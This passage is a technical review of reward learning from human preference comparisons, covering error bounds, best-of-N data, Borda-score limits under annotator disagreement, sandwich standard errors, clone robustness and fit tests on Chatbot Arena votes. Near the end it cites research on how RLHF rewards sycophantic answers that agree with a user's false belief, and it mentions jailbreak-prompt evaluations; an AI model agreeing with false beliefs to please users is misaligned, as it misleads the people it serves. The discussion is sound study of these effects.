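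The mean squared error of the estimated gaps on test pairs is at most a constant times K/λ. The term K depends on how flexible the class of reward functions is and typically shrinks like 1/√n. This is slower than the 1/n in the squared version of Zhu and colleagues' bound, which is the price of covering every class. A pair can end up in the wrong order only if the error in its gap is at least as large as its margin, so for every k > 0,

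accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D·K/(k²λ),

where D is a constant. The last term limits the share of pairs whose gap is off by more than k. If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.02, at least 0.90 − 0.02/0.25, or 82%, are in the right order.

Pukdee and colleagues tested each factor on simulated data with 16 items. Spacing the true rewards evenly, without changing their order, made the order easier to learn from few comparisons, but the advantage shrank as data accumulated. They then kept the rewards fixed and varied how often weak or strong answers appeared as the rejected one. Extreme settings gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected answers to maximize connectivity helped only when the margins were large.

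They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a data set of general instructions, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

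SHP gave better accuracy than the two safety-focused data sets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. With only four data sets, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. PKU-SafeRLHF gave slightly better accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test.

### Best-of-N data

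Developers often build comparisons by generating N answers to a prompt and pairing the best with a rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies the effect of N, assuming that the labeler always identifies the best answer.

They start with a case that has an exact solution. Their earlier paper shows that if one draws the chosen and rejected answers independently, with probabilities p₊ and p₋, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and the reward is log(p₊/p₋). Suppose the chosen answer is the best of N and the rejected one is an independent draw from the same language model. Let F be the share of the language model's answers that are no better than x. If no single answer is common, the best of N is x with probability close to N·F^(N−1) times the original probability, so the fitted reward is

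r(s, x) ≈ (N − 1)·log F + constant.

If the rejected answer is instead the worst of another N draws, the fitted reward is about (N − 1)·log(F/(1 − F)). Both formulas give the following reward gaps:

| N | Random rejected answer: 90th vs 50th percentile | Same: 99th vs 90th | Worst rejected answer: 90th vs 50th | Same: 99th vs 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
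| 16 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 33 | 36 |

The order is always right, but the sizes of the gaps depend only on N and the answers' percentiles, not on how much better one answer is than the other.

In practice, both answers come from the same N candidates, so the chosen one is always better and the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gaps grow. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the rewards are bounded, the estimates approach those of the independent case as N increases.

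A larger N widens the margins but concentrates the comparisons on a few answers. When the rejected answer is chosen at random, the comparison graph approaches a star around the best answer. When the rejected answer is the worst one, the graph shrinks toward a single link between the best and the worst, and the answers in between go unmeasured. Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in N. However, their upper bound for random rejected answers includes a term that doesn't depend on N, so connectivity could level off, as expected for a star. In the accuracy bound, N²λ replaces λ, so a larger N helps as long as connectivity falls more slowly than 1/N².

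In simulations with independent rejected answers, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs, but from 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 was at least as accurate. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and answers, a larger N also helped when pairs were few, and N = 2 matched its accuracy with more pairs but never exceeded it. For example, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the N = 2 pairs required half as many generated answers.

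Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are cheap. They estimate that a knockout tournament finds the best of N answers in about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. Finding the best of 16 answers for 2,048 prompts this way takes 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N saves labeling effort only if people can quickly spot the best of many answers, as they perhaps can with images.

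Developers can also change which answers they generate. The gap between two answers widens when more candidates fall between them in quality, so Pukdee and colleagues suggest generating more answers in the quality range where the reward model must tell answers apart. On a safety data set with N = 4, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

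## What the estimate converges to when annotators disagree

The error bounds for reward models assume that all the labels come from one true reward. If annotators disagree, there may be no such reward, even when each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The estimate still converges as labels accumulate, but to a compromise between the annotators' preferences.

### A mixture that no single reward fits

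Take three options and β = 1. Half of the population has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half is indifferent. Averaging the two halves gives the population preference probabilities:

| Pair | Half with preferences | Indifferent half | Population | Population log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| A over C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.741 | 1.05 |

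Under a single Bradley-Terry reward, log-odds are reward gaps, so the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here the first two add up to 1.60, but the actual log-odds of A over C are 1.05. The indifferent half of the annotators choose between A and C at random, so however strongly the other half prefers A, it can't beat C more than 75% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.10.

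Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model generally can't represent a mixture of such models. It can when there are only two options, because some reward gap always matches the one probability, or when all annotators have the same utilities, because all the models in the mixture are then identical.

If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C approach the same number g. A's expected wins must equal its actual wins, so σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.690 + 0.741, which gives g ≈ 0.63. The average utilities are 2, 1 and 0, so the corresponding gaps between them are 1. Even with unlimited data, the fitted model also gets every pair slightly wrong. It predicts 0.652 for A over B and for B over C, where the true probability is 0.690, and 0.779 for A over C, where the true probability is 0.741.

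### The closest Bradley-Terry model

To find the general rule, let w_xy be the share of all comparisons that are between x and y. Write p for the population preference probability p(x ≻ y) and q for the fitted probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), with β = 1 from here on. As the number of labels grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

Σ w_xy·[p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q)],

where the sum covers all compared pairs. Subtracting p·log p + (1 − p)·log(1 − p) inside the brackets changes nothing about which rewards are best, because p doesn't depend on the rewards. What remains is −Σ w_xy·D(p‖q), where

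D(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the fitted probability. The limiting reward therefore minimizes the average divergence from the population preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it.

This is a case of a general result about wrong models. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate still has a well-defined limit when the model is false, and interpreted that limit in terms of divergence. White credits Huber with very general conditions for convergence, and warns that the limit may not be the quantity one wanted. Pukdee and colleagues prove the result for preference data, including when a neural network computes the rewards. In that case, the limit is the closest model the network can represent.

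The divergence is zero only if q = p. It grows without bound if q approaches 0 or 1 while p stays in between, so the limiting estimate does not give confident predictions that the population would often contradict. If the comparison graph is connected and each item in every compared pair is sometimes preferred, the limiting rewards are finite and unique up to an added constant.

In the three-option example, the smallest achievable average divergence is about 0.005 bits per comparison. With a divergence this small, a standard test at the 5% level would need roughly 1,100 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that the model is wrong, even though the fitted gaps are more than a third smaller than the average-utility gaps. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the fitted rewards match the average utilities.

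### When one reward fits exactly

According to Xing, an exact fit is possible if and only if the population log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs. In the example, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55, so no exact fit exists.

The condition is necessary because reward gaps sum to zero around any cycle. It is also sufficient, because we can set one option's reward to 0 and find every other reward by adding up log-odds along a path from that option. Two paths to the same option form a cycle, so the condition ensures that they give the same reward.

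This requirement is stricter than the absence of voting cycles. The example fails it even though majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is not a cycle. If the comparison graph contains no loops, the requirement always holds. Had people compared only A with B and B with C, a single reward would have fitted both pairs perfectly, and it would have predicted that A beats C 83% of the time instead of 74%.

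Xing also shows that when the log-odds are near zero, the limit is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to them. If the three pairs are equally common, this fit spreads the cycle sum evenly over the three links. Subtracting 0.55/3 ≈ 0.18 from the gap of 0.80 gives 0.62, close to the exact 0.63.

Real votes violate the cycle condition too. Xing examined 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log-odds that no reward can represent made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares, compared with 4.3% in the three-option example. Sampling noise also produces such a part, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The share averaged 2.5% across these data sets and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

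The misfit was small, roughly 0.0013 bits per comparison after a correction for noise. The result also depends somewhat on how ties are treated, since counting them as half a win each raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. Xing attributes the misfit to voters noticing some differences between answers more readily than others, but acknowledges that pooling different voters and prompts could have the same effect.

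Pukdee and colleagues approach exact fit from the data instead of from the annotators. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a random record in the data set has x as the winner and y as the loser. One reward fits exactly if and only if there is a positive function h with

P(x, y)/P(y, x) = h(x)/h(y)

for every compared pair. The reward is then log h. Drawing the winner and the loser independently, as in the best-of-N analysis, meets this condition with h = p₊/p₋.

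Independence isn't necessary for the Bradley-Terry model to fit. If a data set never pairs an option with itself and every option both wins and loses, the data can't be independent, but the model may still fit. Whenever it does, some independent data set has exactly the same choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can enforce independence by taking winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one. The model then fits perfectly by construction, and the reward describes the two generators, whether or not anyone shares the preferences it implies.

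### Limiting rewards rank options by Borda score

The divergence rule doesn't directly show which option gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found a simple answer when every pair is equally likely. Shirali and colleagues restate it for any distribution μ from which both members of a pair are drawn independently.

The proof starts from the fact that maximum likelihood matches expected wins to observed wins. In the limit, this means that for every option x,

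Σ_y w_xy·σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y w_xy·p(x ≻ y).

If both members of each pair are independent draws from μ, then w_xy is proportional to μ(x)·μ(y). Dividing both sides by μ(x) leaves

Σ_y μ(y)·σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y μ(y)·p(x ≻ y).

We can include y = x in the sums by letting x beat itself with probability 1/2, which adds μ(x)/2 to both sides. The right side is then the probability that x beats an opponent drawn from μ, which is the *Borda score* of x.

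Let F(t) = Σ_y μ(y)·σ(t − r(y)), so that the left side is F(r(x)). F is the same function for every option, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. One option therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The step that divides by μ(x) uses independence. Without independence, different options face different mixes of opponents, so no single function F applies to all of them. The theorem also requires a separate reward for every option. If options share parameters, as in a neural network, observed and expected wins need not match for each option.

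In the three-option example with equally common options, the Borda scores are 0.64, 0.50 and 0.36, in the same order as the fitted rewards. Zermelo had proved the equivalent result for a chess tournament in which all pairs meet equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to people who disagree, where it shows that the statistical method acts as a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting and auction rules, treats the connection as established.

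### What a Borda ranking rewards

In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, similarly, an option's Borda score in preference data is its average percentile in people's individual rankings if people choose without error and all options are equally common. Someone who slightly prefers an option to the alternatives adds as much to its score as someone whose life depends on it.

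They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. If 80% of users always choose the answer without this information and 20% always choose the answer with it, the limiting reward gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favor of leaving it out. The size of the benefit to poorer students doesn't affect this number.

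However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the limiting rewards follow majority preference. In one of Xing's examples, people prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4), and B to C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). If all pairs are equally common, the limiting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks highest because of its large win over C, even though most people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible even when every majority agrees with the average utilities.

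The limiting rewards rank the options by average utility if each person's deviations from the population averages are independent across options and come from the same, reasonably regular distribution. Thurstone's simplest model meets this condition. The Pell Grant example does not, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice. In general, no method can recover even the order of the average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone.

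Annotators can also have an incentive to vote tactically, as voters do in a Borda election. An annotator who wants A to get the highest reward, and sees B as its main rival, can label C as better than B regardless of their real opinion. This lowers B's Borda score without lowering A's.

### Experiments on hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed.

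They first tested the theorem on simulated choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered a had utility a if it was below 0.8. From 0.8 up, a hidden variable set the utility to either 2a or 0 with equal probability. The average utility is a in both cases, so option 1 is the best on average. But its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's, while the score just below 0.8 is 0.90. The rewards they fitted to the comparisons closely followed the Borda score, not the average utility.

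Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version the distribution is normal, with a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), and the model predicts that x beats y with probability

Φ((m(x) − m(y))/√(s(x)² + s(y)²)).

The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. The spread is meant to reflect hidden context, so it doesn't have to shrink as the amount of data grows.

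They tried both versions on HH-RLHF, a public data set of chatbot conversations. Annotators had labeled half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless, so combining the halves hides which criterion was used for each comparison. They then used the reward model to score pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher. They also measured how often the more helpful response scored higher on ordinary prompts.

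| Training labels and method | Prefers harmful response | Picks more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined, normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined, score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

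The risk-averse versions rank each response by the first percentile of its distribution. A harmful but useful answer scores well on one criterion and badly on the other, so its distribution is wide and its first percentile is low. Ranking this way cut the rate of harmful preferences from 25.1% to as little as 13.4% and lowered helpfulness by about two percentage points. Without risk aversion, both new methods did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one.

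The method also detected the hidden criterion without having it as an input. In the normal version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data. With score levels, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. The drop for combined data within each version indicates a hidden criterion, but a single share does not, since 53% occurs both for the combined data in the normal version and for the harmlessness labels alone with score levels.

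These results show that mixing two criteria affects a real reward model. They don't test the Borda theorem, which requires many comparisons of the same options and a separate reward for each option. The new method is also misspecified, because it treats the scores of the two responses as independent even though the same annotator judges both by the same criterion.

### The sandwich covariance

When annotators disagree, the estimate still approaches its limit at a rate of one over the square root of the sample size, but the usual standard errors are wrong. The derivation of the correct ones closely follows the one-parameter version in the Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016).

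Let n annotators, drawn at random from the population, give d labels each. Let sᵢ be the slope of annotator i's log-likelihood at the limiting rewards r*, added up over that person's d labels. The average of sᵢ over the population is zero, because r* maximizes the expected log-likelihood. At the estimate r̂, the slopes of the n actual annotators sum to zero. Near r*, the slope changes approximately in a straight line, so

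0 ≈ (1/n)·Σᵢ sᵢ − H(r̂ − r*),

where H is the expected curvature per annotator. Solving for the error and taking its covariance gives

Cov(r̂) ≈ H⁺VH⁺/n,

where V is the covariance matrix of sᵢ, and H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H with the rewards constrained to sum to zero. This is the *sandwich covariance*, so called because V lies between two copies of H⁺.

If the model is true for everyone and all labels are independent, V equals H and the expression reduces to H⁺/n, the inverse-information formula for a population without disagreement. Wu and colleagues derive that formula the same way, by adding up slopes by annotator, but they assume that all annotators share the same rewards. White concludes that the standard tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and that tests based on the more general covariance can replace them.

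V can differ from H because the fitted probabilities are wrong, or because labels from the same person are correlated. In the three-option example with one label per person, the wrong probabilities make the correct standard error of the gap between A and C only about 3% larger than the usual one, but correlation can have a much larger effect.

### More annotators or more labels from each

The effect of correlation is easiest to see with a single pair. Let each person have their own probability of picking x, with mean p and variance v across the population. If n people each judge the pair d times, with independent errors, the variance of x's share of the wins is

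v/n + (p(1 − p) − v)/(nd).

The first term comes from having sampled n particular people and does not depend on d. The second comes from people's inconsistency and shrinks as they give more labels. A second label from the same person counts as much as a label from somebody new only if v is zero, meaning that everybody has the same probability.

The sandwich formula extends this to several options. In the three-option example, any one of an annotator's labels is good evidence of which half they belong to, so labels from the same annotator are correlated. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gap between A and C for 1,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs. This estimate converges to 1.26 as the number of labels grows.

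| Annotators | Labels each | Usual standard error | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

A thousand labels from 100 people give about as precise an estimate as 350 labels that each come from a different person, and a thousand from 10 people are equivalent to about 47. With 100 annotators, the standard error can't fall below 0.15, however many labels each person gives. As each person's labels increase, the estimate converges to the limiting reward for those 100 people, which differs from the population's because the sample won't contain the two halves of the population in exactly equal numbers.

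To estimate V, an analyst adds up each annotator's slopes and computes the covariance of the totals. This requires a record of who gave each label. Without that record, the analyst has to treat all labels as independent and would report 0.10 in every row of the table.

The same floor appears in the finite-sample bounds of Gölz and colleagues. They assume m options and pairs drawn independently from μ, and write μ_min for the probability of the rarest option. If there are enough labels in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed win share of every pair differs from p(x ≻ y) by at most a constant times

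√(log(m/δ)/(n·min{1, d·μ_min²})) + log(m/δ)/(n·μ_min²).

The number of labels per person, d, appears only inside the minimum. Increasing d lowers the bound until d reaches 1/μ_min², after which the minimum stays at 1. For ten equally common options, this threshold is 100 labels per person. Beyond it, only a larger n lowers the bound. The bound for Borda scores has the same first term.

The calculation behind it is short. Let q be the probability that a random pair is {x, y}, and kᵢ the number of times that annotator i receives this pair. The proof assumes that a person who sees the same pair again gives the same answer, so annotator i contributes kᵢ identical labels. The variance of the win share is then at most about

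(1 − q)/(ndq) + 1/n.

The first part arises because few people receive the pair when d is small. The second part remains even when everyone has received the pair, because each person still contributes only one opinion.

This is a worst case because it assumes identical answers. If people err independently each time, the floor is v/n, which is lower unless everyone is perfectly consistent. In the example, v is 0.058 for A against C, while p(1 − p) is 0.19, so repeated labels help more than the bound implies.

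If recruiting more people costs nothing extra, the most efficient way to estimate the limiting reward from a fixed number of labels is to collect one label from each of many people. But finding out which preferences go together in the same person requires multiple labels from the same person.

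## How the choice of compared pairs changes the limiting reward

The limiting reward minimizes an average divergence in which each pair counts in proportion to how often people compare it. These weights don't matter if one reward fits every pair exactly. If annotators disagree, changing the weights changes the limiting reward, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the effect.

In the earlier example where half the population is indifferent, the population log-odds are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.05 for A over C. If people compare only two of the pairs, the fitted model matches the log-odds for both exactly, and those two values determine its log-odds for the third.

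| Pairs compared | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| B–C and A–C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| All three equally | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

The annotators are the same in every row, but A's lead over B ranges from 0.25 to 0.80. The order of the options stays the same in this example but changes in others.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

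Social choice theorists judge voting rules by *axioms*, conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the rewards follow it.

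When every option has its own reward and all pairs are equally common, maximum likelihood satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone ranks x above y, then x beats every other option at least as often as y does, so x has the higher Borda score. Reward models, however, share parameters between options. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit can violate both axioms when the rewards and the voters' own rankings are linear in the same known features.

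The counterexample has three options and a near-copy of each. In the version below, 70% of voters rank the options by the sum of the two features, and 30% prefer a low first feature. All voters choose without error.

| Option | Features | Score for the 70% | Score for the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 |
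| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c. If all 15 pairs are equally common, the fitted weights are about 0.56 on the first feature and 0.02 on the second, so the reward for c′ is 0.005 lower than the reward for c. This violates both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. The latter is violated because the ranking of the 70% matches the majority preference on every pair, and a linear reward could have produced that ranking.

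The vote is always 70 to 30 on the other 14 pairs. The best compromise for those pairs makes the gap between a and b about equal to the gap between b and c, which leaves almost no weight for the second feature, where c′ has its advantage. Comparing c′ with c can't correct this, because the two options have nearly the same features and their reward gap hardly affects the likelihood. If people compared c with c′ nine times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would rank the two correctly.

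Noothigattu and colleagues proved earlier that maximum likelihood can violate majority consistency, but their proof relied on some pairs having more comparisons than others. The example above doesn't require this imbalance. Ge and colleagues prove that the violation can also occur when the logistic loss is replaced with essentially any other convex loss.

Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two if their parameters are bounded. Their counterexamples use more options as the model grows. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is 112 for degree 10. No fixed polynomial degree is enough for every list of options, though a flexible enough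 model can handle any particular list.

### Near-duplicate options

A language model that answers the same question many times may produce many near-copies of one answer. Each near-copy adds comparisons with all the other answers, which changes the mix of answers that each one is compared with.

Take the earlier example in which people prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. This could be a population in which 60% rank A first, 40% rank it last, and 88% prefer B to C. Adding an exact copy of one option, with all pairs equally common, changes the limiting rewards as follows:

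| Options | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 |
| With a copy of B | 1.32 | 1.30 | 0 |
| With a copy of C | 0.85 | 1.26 | 0 |

Adding a copy of B puts A first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A wins about 60% of the time against every opponent, so its Borda score stays the same, while B's big win over C counts for less in B's score. Adding a copy of C also leaves preferences unchanged, but it increases B's lead.

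Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding an option that is similar enough to an existing one hardly changes any reward. They require this only when the observed win shares match the population's probabilities, because otherwise the new option could bring useful data. They prove that maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards isn't robust to approximate clones.

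Their alternative gives each option x a weight w(x), the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to x than to any other option in the data. The comparison of x with y counts in proportion to w(x)·w(y). Suppose the space is a unit square and the options are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375 before the copy was added. In the example with an exact copy of B, the two copies would share B's weight equally, and the rewards would return to 0.98, 1.11 and 0.

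Procaccia and colleagues prove that this estimator is robust if each person's utilities change smoothly with the features. They also show that it approximates a fit to every possible answer in the space, using the nearest answer in the data in place of each missing one. The ranking therefore depends less on which answers are in the data, but it now depends on how the analyst defines the space and measures distance. If the space includes large regions of answers that nobody would write, the answers in the data closest to those regions get a lot of weight.

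They illustrate the method with descriptions of Paris written by the language model GPT-4o mini, which also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but hardly changed the averages under the weighted one. This is a single constructed case, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

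### A formula for small log-odds

Xing derives a formula that shows how the weights and the disagreement combine. Write ℓ_xy for the population log-odds of x over y. For small t, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, so the condition that expected wins equal observed wins becomes

Σ_y w_xy·(ℓ_xy − (r(x) − r(y))) = 0 for every option x.

The rewards that satisfy these equations minimize the weighted squared error Σ w_xy·(ℓ_xy − (r(x) − r(y)))². In matrix form, with the rewards summing to zero,

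r ≈ (GᵀWG)⁺GᵀWℓ.

Here ℓ lists the log-odds of all compared pairs, W is a diagonal matrix of their weights, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. G has one row per pair, with 1 for the first option, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere, so Gr lists the reward gaps. If all log-odds are at most ε in absolute value, the formula's error is of order ε³. Reward gaps always sum to zero around a cycle, so the formula finds the list closest to ℓ that also sums to zero around every cycle, which is called a *projection* of ℓ.

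With three options, the projection removes the cycle sum s = ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC − ℓ_AC. Each pair's ℓ changes by a share of s inversely proportional to the pair's weight, so the pairs people compare least are distorted most.

In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is positive, so the majority prefers the better option in every pair. The cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. If the pairs are equally common, the fit subtracts a third of this sum from each log-odds around the cycle, and the fitted gap between A and B is ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3. With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B, so the fit ranks B above A. Setting ε = 0.4 gives the 60% and 88% preferences in the previous example.

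More comparisons of A with B would reduce that pair's share of the distortion. If the other two pairs are equally common, A receives the highest reward once A–B comparisons make up more than half of the total. At ε = 0.4, the threshold calculated from the exact likelihood equations is 42%.

The limiting reward also depends on who judges which pair. Given the same utility gap, some annotators choose the higher-utility option far more consistently than others. Giving B–C to careful annotators and A–B to careless ones could therefore create a nonzero cycle sum even if everyone had the same utilities. Assigning annotators to pairs at random would prevent this distortion.

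### Does one reward fit real votes?

Xing's test on Chatbot Arena measured the *cyclic* part of the log-odds, which the projection discards. Its share in the 15,001 votes was 4.2%, against 2.5% expected from noise (p = 0.008). The votes covered 74 pairs of 32 language models. The 32 fitted rewards have only 31 independent differences, so the votes can depart from the Bradley-Terry model in 74 − 31 = 43 independent ways. A standard likelihood-ratio test also rejected the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.007).

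This rejects the hypothesis that one reward per model generated the votes, but the fit loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares. Xing proves that, for small log-odds, the loss in natural-log units is one-eighth of the weighted mean square of the cyclic part. That rule gives 0.0038 bits here, close to the actual loss even though some log-odds were as large as 1.8.

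Part of the loss is sampling noise, which alone would give a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 43. The observed statistic was 70.6. Dividing the excess by twice the number of votes gives the corrected loss of about 0.0013 bits. By the one-eighth rule, this loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.085 in the log-odds, or two percentage points in the predicted probability. An error of this size would reverse only majorities narrower than about 52 to 48. In the example where the fit reverses A and B, the cyclic share is much larger, at 31%.

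The two readings are compatible, because almost any real population would fail a test of exact fit given enough votes. The size of the misfit is therefore more informative than the p-value. Some errors could still be much larger than the typical one, but no cycle of three models stood out after Xing adjusted for the number of cycles examined.

The rejection also depends on how one counts ties, which made up 31% of all votes. It holds if one requires at least 50 or 200 decisive votes per pair instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008). Counting ties as half-wins raises the p-value to 0.06, and the result is no longer significant if one also includes pairs with few comparisons. Xing regards ties as uninformative labels that dilute the signal. If ties instead mean that people found the answers equally good, they belong in the data, and the evidence against a single reward is weaker.

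A good fit wouldn't show that the rewards are right, either. If people favor a familiar format, and this adds the same amount to an option's log-odds against every opponent, all cycle sums stay at zero, the reward includes the bias, and Xing's test can't detect it.

A small misfit can also matter more for some questions than for others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, compare answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it. If one reward fits exactly, the agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds between the two groups favor them. If the model is wrong, this can fail. But the average reward gap is at least

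average log-odds − e/(δ(1 − δ)),

where e is the average error in the predicted probabilities between the groups, and all those probabilities, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an error of 0.02 and δ = 0.1, average log-odds above 0.22 in favor of the agreeing answers guarantee that they also get the higher average reward.

### How much data a test needs

Makur and Singh work out how large a deviation from the Bradley-Terry model has to be before any test can detect it. Their own test uses the fact that, under the model,

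(γ_x + γ_y)·p(x ≻ y) = γ_x

for every pair. It estimates the strengths in much the same way as Rank Centrality, then adds up the squared violations of this equation. Squaring requires an estimate of p², and getting one without bias takes at least two labels for the same pair, so the test ignores pairs with only one. It can't show anything about pairs that nobody compared.

Suppose each pair of N options has k labels, and the true probabilities differ from the closest Bradley-Terry model by a root-mean-square amount δ. The sum has about N² terms. In units of the noise in one term, the deviation adds an amount of order kN²δ² to the sum, while the noise in the whole sum grows like N. The deviation therefore becomes detectable when δ is of order 1/√(Nk). Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this order when people compare every pair. Doubling N lowers this threshold as much as doubling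 k does, but takes about twice as many labels in total.

They also show that a deviation of order 1/√N can be enough to make a Bradley-Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking. Maximum likelihood always gives the Borda ranking when all pairs are equally common, so this result concerns other fitting methods, such as Rank Centrality. With only a few labels per pair, the smallest deviation a test can detect is also of order 1/√N, so a misfit that changes the ranking can be barely detectable.

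### Following the majority

Reward models work well in practice despite these failures. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, suggest this is because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, maximum likelihood satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the highest reward to any answer that beats all the others.

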